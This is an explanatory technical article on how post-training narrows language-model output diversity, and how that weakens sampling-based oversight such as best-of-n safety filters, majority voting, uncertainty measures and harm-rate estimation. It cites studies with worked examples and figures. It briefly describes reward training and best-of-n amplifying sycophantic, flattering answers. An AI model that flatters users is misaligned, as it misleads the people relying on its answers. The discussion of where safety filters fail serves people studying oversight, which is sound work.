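# How low output diversity affects safety and oversight methods that rely on sampling

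## What a low-entropy policy is, and why oversight relies on sampling

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output ends, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Many methods for checking models draw several outputs and use the differences between them to pick the best one, take a vote, gauge how unsure the model is, look for failures, or estimate how often harm occurs. These methods rely on the outputs differing, but the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot or reasoning system often makes them differ less. How much this matters depends on the method and on which kind of difference is lost.

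### Policies, sampling and temperature

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning describe a model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the situation is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so for each prompt a policy is also a probability distribution over complete outputs, which is the useful way to think of it here.

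Nobody can write this distribution out, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token outputs has 470 digits. Someone who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to a certain request cannot look up the figure, even with full access to the model's weights. The practical approach is to sample outputs and judge them.

How much the draws reveal depends on how spread out the distribution is. The standard measure of this is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Suppose a question has four possible answers. A policy that gives each answer a 25% probability has an entropy of 1.39. A policy that gives the first answer 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.17, about the same as if there were 1.2 equally likely answers. The second is a low-entropy policy because most of its probability is on a few outputs.

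Ten draws from the even policy include 3.8 of the four answers on average. Ten draws from the uneven policy include 1.3 on average, and about three times in four all ten are identical. Both policies can still produce every answer, but an outcome with probability $s$ appears at least once in $n$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that outcomes much rarer than $1/n$ will usually not appear in the sample.

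Temperature is a sampling setting that raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If each of the four answers were a single token, a temperature of 2 would turn 97/1/1/1 into roughly 77/8/8/8, and a temperature of 0.5 would push the leading answer above 99.9%. The even policy stays even at any temperature. Raising the temperature restores diversity in this example, but it is often harder with real models. Temperature acts on every token and over the whole vocabulary, so a setting high enough to bring back the suppressed sensible answers may also bring in nonsense.

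### Wording, answers and behaviour

"Entropy" can mean several things in this literature, and conflating them causes much confusion. Token entropy is the spread of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a text. Answer entropy is the spread over distinct final answers or meanings, regardless of wording. Safety researchers often need an even coarser measure, the spread over behaviours, such as complying with a request or refusing it.

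If $Y$ is the full text of an output and $Z$ is the answer it gives, the total entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The first part is variety of answers, and the second is variety of wording within an answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) applies the same split to correct solutions to math problems, with solution strategies in place of answers. Either part can shrink while the other grows.

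Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra", or "Canberra, although many people guess Sydney". These replies have high token entropy but zero answer entropy, because they all give the same answer. If a model instead fills in the same fifty-token template every time, with a single one-token slot that reads 12 in half the outputs and 15 in the other half, its answer entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. Its average token entropy is only about 0.014 nats, because the other forty-nine tokens are certain. Neither measure reliably shows how much a model's behaviour varies. One model may always refuse a request for a poison recipe, but on five different grounds and in a hundred wordings. Another may have one stock refusal and one stock compliance, and comply in a tenth of its outputs. Only the second model's behaviour varies, although its token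 entropy is lower.

In real models, token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question from models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In ProRL, a small reasoning model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In the larger DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B were trained from the same starting point, but Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

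The pattern is even starker in fiction. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories from a base model with stories from its fully trained descendant. The trained model's stories had a more varied vocabulary, with that measure rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but they were more similar in meaning, with the average distance between stories falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

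A reported fall in token entropy is weak evidence that a model's answers or behaviour have become less diverse, and a reported rise does not show that they remain diverse. Token entropy can still be informative, though. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that, within training runs of a single model, token entropy closely tracked the diversity of responses, and its collapse was associated with overconfidence.

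### Why training concentrates probability

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which output is better. In its usual form it maximises a reward while penalising distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$. That distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(y \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

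The optimal policy multiplies the old probability of each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward $R$. In the four-answer example, if each answer starts at 25% and one earns a reward one point higher than the rest, a $\beta$ of about 0.22 raises that answer to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each. With $\beta$ ten times smaller, a lead of a tenth of a point has the same effect.

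One response can easily gain a small reward advantage over another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour responses the base model already rates as likely, even between responses matched for correctness. A reward that captured these judgements perfectly would still favour the conventional answer, and the exponential would amplify that small advantage into a larger difference in probability.

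In theory, RLVR should reduce diversity less. The reward is one for a correct output and zero for a wrong one, so two correct outputs get the same multiplier and keep their original probability ratio, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) stress in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. Only wrong outputs should become less likely. But many training runs drop the KL penalty, which leaves the total probability of being correct as the objective. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that a policy with all its probability on one correct path is then optimal. Any other distribution over correct paths is also optimal, so the objective allows diversity to be lost but doesn't require it.

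The pressure towards low entropy comes from training a model on its own samples. A correct path that holds 60% of the probability is sampled, and so reinforced, far more often than an equally correct path that holds 2%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts and only with careful tuning. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many of the standard algorithms lower entropy during training.

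Some loss of diversity is what a developer wants, because a model that stops making mistakes has fewer distinct outputs. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from eliminating errors and how much came from narrowing among correct outputs, and the proportions varied widely by task. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

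The concentration also occurs on questions the model can't answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured answer entropy over 256 responses per question and found that RLVR lowered it at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On those questions, the probability often concentrates on a wrong answer, which makes the model harder to check because its outputs agree with each other but are mistaken.

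### The 2022 dispute over "mode collapse"

Concern about low output diversity entered AI safety discussion through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a collection of observations from the AI safety company Conjecture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* described text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same non-committal answer every time at temperature 1, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

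The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference tuning at the time, but its author later added a prominent correction because the model had not been trained with RLHF. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which draws on OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate human-written demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

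Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tried similar prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the fixation on 97. Across a handful of prompts, no consistent ordering emerged between the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models, and in some cases the RLHF model had the higher entropy. The author acknowledged that the test was small, and commenters pointed out that the original GPT-3 was not the base of the later models. Another objection was that the follow-up measured the spread of a single next token, which can miss sameness across whole outputs. An earlier RLHF-trained model had become known for steering every story to a wedding party, and a model like that could have ordinary token entropy until it reached the wedding.

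The observations from 2022 are still valid, but the diagnosis has not held up. It remained unclear whether RLHF was worse than supervised fine-tuning, because nobody outside OpenAI could compare the same model before and after each step.

### Diversity through the stages of one model

Open models have since made that comparison possible. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released the base model and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO, preference tuning without a separate reward model) and RLVR. They drew ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 and fed each set in sequence to a separate base model. Their score starts with how unpredictable a response still is to that model, in bits per byte, given the other nine. They then multiply this by a plausibility factor so that gibberish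 does not count as diverse.

| Training stage | AlpacaEval (150 general instructions) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity falls at every stage, but very unevenly. On the general instructions, about three quarters of the loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning and almost none during RLVR. Some of the loss measured at supervised fine-tuning may come from the prompt format, because the base model received bare prompts and the later stages received them in a chat format. The score also mixes wording with meaning and covers only the first 100 tokens of each response.

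The order of the stages matters too, since RLVR came last and had little diversity left to remove. The newer Olmo 3 family includes models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that these kept 93% of the base model's diversity of meaning across 15 tasks. In the line that first learned to imitate reasoning traces from two other models, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62%. A sister line ended up about as narrow but lost more of its diversity at DPO (23%, against 4% in the first line). So the training data seem to matter at least as much as the algorithm. However, the 93% diversity figure measures the average distance in meaning between outputs, not answer entropy, which fell in every before-and-after comparison that Wu and colleagues made. Some of the surviving variety was also error. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone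 answered 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 93% for the model tuned on reasoning traces.

Narrowing also doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, on some datasets, some models' outputs vary more than the human text they should match. Whether a model has a low-entropy policy on a given kind of prompt therefore has to be measured.

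### Five uses of sampling

None of the methods examined here needs varied wording for its own sake. What each one does need is different:

- Selection, or best-of-n, draws n outputs and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest, so it needs outputs that differ in quality in ways the scorer can detect.
- Voting, or self-consistency, returns the most frequent of several answers, and it needs wrong answers to scatter while right ones coincide.
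- Measuring doubt, for instance by semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and takes their spread as a sign of uncertainty, which works only if answers disagree more when the model is likely to be wrong.
- Searching for failures by automated red-teaming uses one model to write prompts that provoke another into misbehaving, and the variation has to be in the attacks, which must reach different types of failure instead of rewording one.
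- Estimating how often harm occurs needs harmful outputs probable enough to turn up within the sampling budget, and prompts varied enough that each new draw adds information.

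## Choosing the best of several outputs

In best-of-n, a model generates n outputs for a prompt, and the user receives the one a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is often a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an output, but it can also be a set of unit tests or a proof checker. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. However, the model must generate n outputs for every one the user sees.

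The same procedure becomes a safety filter if the scorer estimates how likely each output is to do harm. The filter can return the least risky candidate, or it can discard every candidate above a risk threshold and return the most useful of the rest. If every candidate is above the threshold, the filter can refuse by returning nothing.

### Spread within a prompt

Best-of-n chooses among candidates for the same prompt, so its gain depends on how much scores vary within a prompt. A model that answers easy questions well and hard ones badly has scores that vary widely across a test set, but if all its answers to any given question are equally good, best-of-16 does no better than a single draw.

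If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the best of n outputs is

$$\mu + \sigma\, c(n)$$

where $c(n)$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It depends only on n, and it grows slowly. Compare a broad policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to a narrow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25:

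| n | c(n) | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 1.59 |

The narrow policy is far better on single outputs. The broad policy overtakes it at about n = 7 and its lead keeps growing, because each increase in $c(n)$ raises the broad policy's score by four times as much. Anyone who compared the two models on one output each would therefore choose the wrong one for best-of-16.

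### Outputs that are acceptable or not

Many safety checks only pass or fail an output. If one output is acceptable with probability $p$, a perfect checker finds an acceptable one among $n$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, as in the previous section.

If a policy's outputs are acceptable 70% of the time on every prompt, then with n = 8 all the draws fail on about one prompt in 15,000, so selection raises the success rate from 70% to about 99.99%. A policy that always succeeds on 80 prompts out of 100 and always fails on the other 20 has a better average on single draws, but it stays at 80% however many outputs the software draws. Even a little variation on the failing prompts would help. If each of those 20 had a 5% chance of an acceptable output per draw, eight draws would produce an acceptable output for about a third of them, raising the total to about 87%.

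When all eight outputs for a prompt are bad, a filter that must return one returns the least bad, while a filter that can refuse blocks them all. With a perfect checker, the filter that can refuse gives the user 20 refusals per 100 prompts and no harmful outputs, so the lack of variation reduces usefulness but not safety.

### How far selection can move a policy

Best-of-n changes what the user sees without changing the model. Suppose $u$ is the share of the policy's probability on outputs that score below a given output. If no two outputs tie, selection multiplies that output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, which is at most n. At n = 16, the factor is close to 16 for the very best outputs and about 0.0005 for the median one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) bases its analysis of best-of-n on this kind of reweighting.

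Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit the result to Beirami and colleagues and to Mroueh, and note that in general it is an upper bound, tight only under certain assumptions.

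A low-entropy policy usually stays well below the bound, because many of its draws are the same output. Suppose a perfect scorer ranks one answer highest for the two four-answer policies from the previous section. Under the even policy, that answer has a 25% probability, and best-of-16 returns it 99% of the time. Under the 97/1/1/1 policy, if the top-ranked answer is one of the 1% answers, best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time. If the 97% answer is ranked second, selection moves this policy by 0.29 nats, compared with 1.33 for the even one. Aminian and colleagues also show that average true reward cannot rise by more than the full reward range times the square root of half the KL divergence. For the uneven policy, that limit is 38% of the range.

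Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make the dependence on the original policy precise. They ask how well the base policy $\pi_0$ covers the answers that a better policy $\pi^*$ would give:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ simply draws from the base policy's good answers and skips the rest, $C$ is one divided by the probability of a good answer, so it is 4 when good answers hold 25% of the probability and 100 when they hold 1%. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and provided n is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall of best-of-n from $\pi^*$ is at most

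$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. More draws shrink the part that comes from not having found a good answer, but they inflate the part that comes from trusting the scorer.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any method that only samples outputs and reads their probabilities and scores, the shortfall is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in some cases. Their own algorithm matches this lower bound up to constants. It accepts candidates with a probability that rises with their score, instead of always taking the top one, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. But the bound still depends on $C$, so with an imperfect scorer, a cleverer selection rule cannot make up for good answers that the policy almost never gives.

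### When the scorer is wrong

With an imperfect scorer, more candidates can make the result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, and Huang and colleagues observed it on grade-school maths problems. This happens because a larger sample is more likely to include a bad output that the scorer wrongly ranks highest. Suppose one output in a thousand is like this. Best-of-16 then returns such an output 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

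If training narrows a policy by removing outputs that a flawed scorer overrates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is less likely to select one of them. Low diversity can also help when a filter is able to reject every candidate. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful outputs, and the policy produces only harmful outputs on some prompt. If all eight candidates are identical, a deterministic filter treats them all the same way, so the chance that a harmful output gets through is 5%. If the candidates differ enough for the filter's mistakes to be independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 34%.

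This protection is unreliable, though, because a developer who trained the policy against the same flawed scorer may have concentrated probability on the outputs that the scorer overrates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that both best-of-n and reward training amplify a bad behaviour when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring outputs. If all n samples give the flattering answer, best-of-n can only return that answer.

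The spread in true quality can also shrink while the spread in the scorer's errors stays the same. This could happen if a policy gives one answer in many wordings and the scorer reacts to wording. Suppose the scorer in the earlier normal example adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The improvement in true quality from best-of-16 then falls from 1.77 to 1.58 for the broad policy and from 0.44 to 0.20 for the narrow policy. The narrow policy loses proportionally more because most of the variation in its scores now comes from the scorer's errors.

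### Evidence that answer diversity predicts the gain

In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether low-compute measurements of a model's outputs can predict how much it will gain from best-of-n. They used 56 configurations, each combining a model with 2 to 9 billion parameters, one of six post-training methods, and a task (maths for 40, programming for 16). Each configuration produced 64 samples per prompt on 200 prompts, at three temperatures. They measured the gain as the accuracy of the answer that a reward model ranked highest, minus the average accuracy of a single sample.

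Their predictor uses four statistics:

- the median answer entropy per prompt
- how much the share of the most common answer varies from prompt to prompt
- how much outputs to the same prompt vary in length
- how early the first correct sample appears

The predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured ranking on held-out groups of configurations. Variety in answers accounts for most of this correlation. On the 50 configurations with complete data, average answer entropy alone had a correlation of 0.889, compared with 0.890 for all four statistics together. The correlation was only 0.31 for a measure of overlapping wording, and 0.14 for first-token entropy on a smaller subset. This is consistent with the previous section's distinction between wording and answers.

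These figures compare predicted gains with measured ones, so they don't by themselves show that gains rise with entropy. Accuracy is also a confounder, since a model that is nearly always right has low answer entropy and little room to improve. But single-sample accuracy alone predicted the ranking poorly (−0.24), so room for improvement can't be the only factor.

The predictor still worked when Zhang and Li switched to a different reward model (0.85) or a post-training method it had not seen (0.78 to 0.94). An earlier version with 18 statistics could not predict the gain from majority voting at all (0.00), and it ranked the programming tasks partly in reverse order (−0.56) when Zhang and Li held them all out. They had compared programs by function name and argument list, but two programs that match on both can behave differently. The quality of an answer entropy measure therefore depends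 on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is a serious difficulty for safety, where there is often no short final answer to compare.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of diversity. It compares sets of candidate solutions to maths problems, where the sets have the same size and average quality but cover different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gained more from best-of-n in all three models tested. In a related experiment, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where the model could carry the alternatives through to a solution.

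Some trained models give a selector very few distinct outputs to choose from. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped similar responses to open-ended prompts. The largest group typically contained 97% of the samples from an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 38% for the corresponding base model, although the base model's responses were much worse.

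Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked diversity and best-of-n results during the training of one model, Pythia-2.8B. The model's representations of different prompts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 would mean the same direction. Rewarding a token in one context therefore tends to raise its probability in others, so the narrowing caused by training on the model's own samples spreads across contexts.

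Over six passes of reinforcement learning, outputs to the same prompt became steadily more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's lead over its supervised starting point narrowed as n, the number of sampled outputs, grew. Tomihari concludes that concentrating probability explains part of the improvement in reward. The rest of the lead needs another explanation. The study tested one small model on general instructions and used a reward model as a proxy for true quality.

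### Has training already absorbed the gain?

A developer could reply that a small benefit from best-of-n is no loss if the final output is just as good. The trained policy may now produce on the first draw what the old one produced only after selection. In the normal-distribution example, one draw from the narrow policy scores 1.00 and the best of four from the broad policy scores 1.03, so training achieves nearly the same score with one draw instead of four.

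*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how many images from a base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, are needed to match one image from the same model after reinforcement learning. The test used 398 prompts that specify objects, counts, colours and positions. If the best base image was always picked, the average was about 7.5 images. About four were enough on the four fifths of prompts that don't specify a position. On the prompts that do, even 32 were too few according to the automatic judges. A person who looked through eight base images for each of these prompts found a correct one for only 52% of them, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

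A picker that someone could deploy did worse. When a vision-language model chose among 16 images from the base model, its choice scored 9.3 points below a single image from the trained model on the main test, and 5.5 to 6.5 points below when people judged. Training therefore improved results more than this best-of-16 selection did. It also extended what the model could do, since the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 tries, while the base model solved 3 that the trained model missed. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of those 20.

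The reply also holds for programs that draw pictures. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised scores at every n tested. By extrapolation, an early checkpoint would need 1 million to 100 million samples to match later ones. The study contrasts this with the 100 to 1,000 samples that Yue and colleagues reported for maths.

In other cases, training makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. The share of problems it solved on one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one team's training runs, reports a similar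 result, with a gain of about two points on the first attempt and a loss of about three over 64 attempts. These losses are small, and they matter only to someone who can generate that many samples and recognise the correct one.

So the reply is right for anyone who takes a single output or selects from a few, and for tasks where training has made the whole range of outputs better than anything the old policy could produce. It fails on prompts where training settled on a bad answer, as with the policy stuck at 80%, and when outputs are selected for a quality that training did not reward. Training can give a policy the gain from selecting for helpfulness without giving it the gain from selecting for safety. A safety filter added later works only if the outputs differ in safety, and training for helpfulness may have removed that variation without making the outputs safe.

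### Training for the best of k

Developers usually train a model to maximize the average reward of a single output. If people will use the model with best-of-n, developers can instead train it to maximize max@k, the expected reward of the best of k outputs.

To estimate it, the training software draws a batch of outputs, forms every possible subset of size k, and records the best reward in each. Each output's credit is the sum of the best rewards from the subsets that contain it, divided by the total number of subsets. For example, suppose the batch has four outputs, k = 2, and the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. If one output is correct, it gets a credit of 1/2 and each wrong output gets 1/6. If two are correct, each correct output gets 1/2 and each wrong one gets 1/3. If three are correct, every pair contains a correct output, so all four get 1/2 and the batch no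 longer pushes the policy to change, whereas ordinary training would keep reinforcing the correct outputs. Max@k training therefore focuses on prompts where success is still rare, and does less to concentrate probability on answers the policy already gives often.

Bagirov and colleagues extended this estimate to training that reuses each batch for several updates. They scored programs by the share of tests passed, and the table compares the average score of one output with the average score of the best of 128. They updated all the trained models three times per batch.

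| Training | CodeContests, one output | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one output | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one pass | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |

For the same amount of training, max@k gives a slightly better best-of-128 score than ordinary training on both sets of problems. Its single-output score is lower, clearly so on CodeContests. Longer ordinary training did even better on LiveCodeBench, so max@k helps only modestly, at least for this model.

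This training objective also suits some uses better than others. In the worked example, training stopped while one output in four was still wrong, because a selector would always find a correct one in any pair. That is acceptable for a coding assistant that runs the tests before it answers. But if "wrong" means harmful and some users receive the model's first output unfiltered, 25% of those outputs would be harmful.

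## Voting among sampled answers

Best-of-n depends on a scorer, and for many questions nobody has a reliable one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which needs no scorer. The method prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several complete outputs, and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems.

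Voting assumes that correct reasoning leads to the same answer by whatever route it takes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the output, but this did no better than counting votes equally (74.1%). Voting also needs answers that software can match, so it suits numbers and option letters better than essays.

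### Where the errors fall

Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its samples. The other 60% could be split among six wrong answers, at 10% each, or all go to a single wrong answer. The table gives the chance that the correct answer wins the vote outright in each case.

| Samples in the vote | Six wrong answers at 10% | One wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 82% | 21% |
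| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A test that draws one output per question can't distinguish these policies. Voting makes the first more accurate and the second less accurate, because a vote over many samples returns the model's most probable answer.

The second policy has lower answer entropy than the first (0.67 against 1.75), but low entropy isn't harmful in itself. Suppose training sharpens the first policy by squaring every answer's probability and rescaling. The correct answer rises from 40% to 73%, and each wrong one falls to 4.5%. A large vote still returns the correct answer, and it improves less on a single sample only because a single sample is now usually correct too. Sharpening the second policy in the same way lowers single-sample accuracy to 31%, and a large vote still returns the wrong answer.

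Training that only exaggerates a model's existing preferences doesn't change the result of a large vote. Voting becomes less accurate when training concentrates scattered errors on one wrong answer until that answer is more common than the correct one.

### Agreement as evidence

People also use the vote to decide how far to trust an answer. If all the samples agree, they may accept it without checking. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a unanimous answer is right:

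$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{P(\text{unanimous} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{unanimous} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{unanimous} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose two policies each have a 70% prior chance of answering a question correctly. The first policy's samples are unanimous on 50% of the questions it gets right and 2% of those it gets wrong, so a unanimous answer has a 98% chance of being right. For the second policy, whose samples are less diverse, the figures are 95% and 60%, so a unanimous answer has only about a 79% chance of being right. Unanimity is more common under the second policy, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

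Disagreement, however, becomes more informative. When the narrow policy's samples disagree, its answer is wrong 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the broad policy. But the narrow policy's samples are unanimous on most of the questions it gets wrong. If a human reviewer checks only the questions on which samples disagree, the errors left unchecked make up 18% of all questions for the narrow policy and 0.6% for the broad policy.

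### The same model with reasoning on and off

It is hard to test whether errors gather on one answer by comparing different models, since they differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can, with the same weights, answer either directly or after writing out a long chain of reasoning. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from each model in each mode, for a total of 74,944 samples.

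The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two different wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Six wrong samples split three, two and one among three answers have an index of 8/30, or 0.27. The index is 1 if all six agree and 0 if all six differ. Althoubi averaged it over every problem with at least two wrong samples.

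| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (contest maths) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (contest maths) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

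The index rose in all ten comparisons. GPQA Diamond questions have only three wrong options, so two wrong answers would match a third of the time if errors were spread evenly among them. Even without reasoning, they matched almost twice that often.

A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, though, so its average covers fewer and harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems. The index rose in the other nine, with a median increase of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction. Six of the nine confidence intervals include zero, so the size of any single increase is uncertain, and the evidence for an effect is that the index rose consistently across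 benchmarks in two models.

Voting among eight samples on MATH-500 removed about the same share of errors with reasoning on as with it off, although voting should help less when errors agree more. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. The gain was smaller in percentage points with reasoning on, but there were also far fewer errors to fix. Voting removed 31% of the errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off. For the 32B model, the shares were 29% and 30%.

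The loss is small because reasoning makes voting somewhat worse on hard problems but also leaves fewer of them, and the two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. When at least half of the samples are correct, the vote almost always returns the right answer, however the errors are distributed. Their distribution matters only on the remaining, harder problems, which reasoning reduced from an average of 36.9% of all problems to 13.6%. (These include problems with no correct samples, which voting cannot solve.) On the harder problems with at least one correct sample, voting found the right answer less often with reasoning than without it: 6.7% of the time against 13.0% for the 8B model, and 14.9% against 20.1% for the 32B model. These differences come from only a few problems, and Althoubi treats them as supporting evidence only.

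They don't cancel for someone who treats agreement as evidence that an answer is right. Within each Qwen3 pair, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. The 8B model's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. Agreement was still a useful signal, and the decline was much smaller than in the illustrative example.

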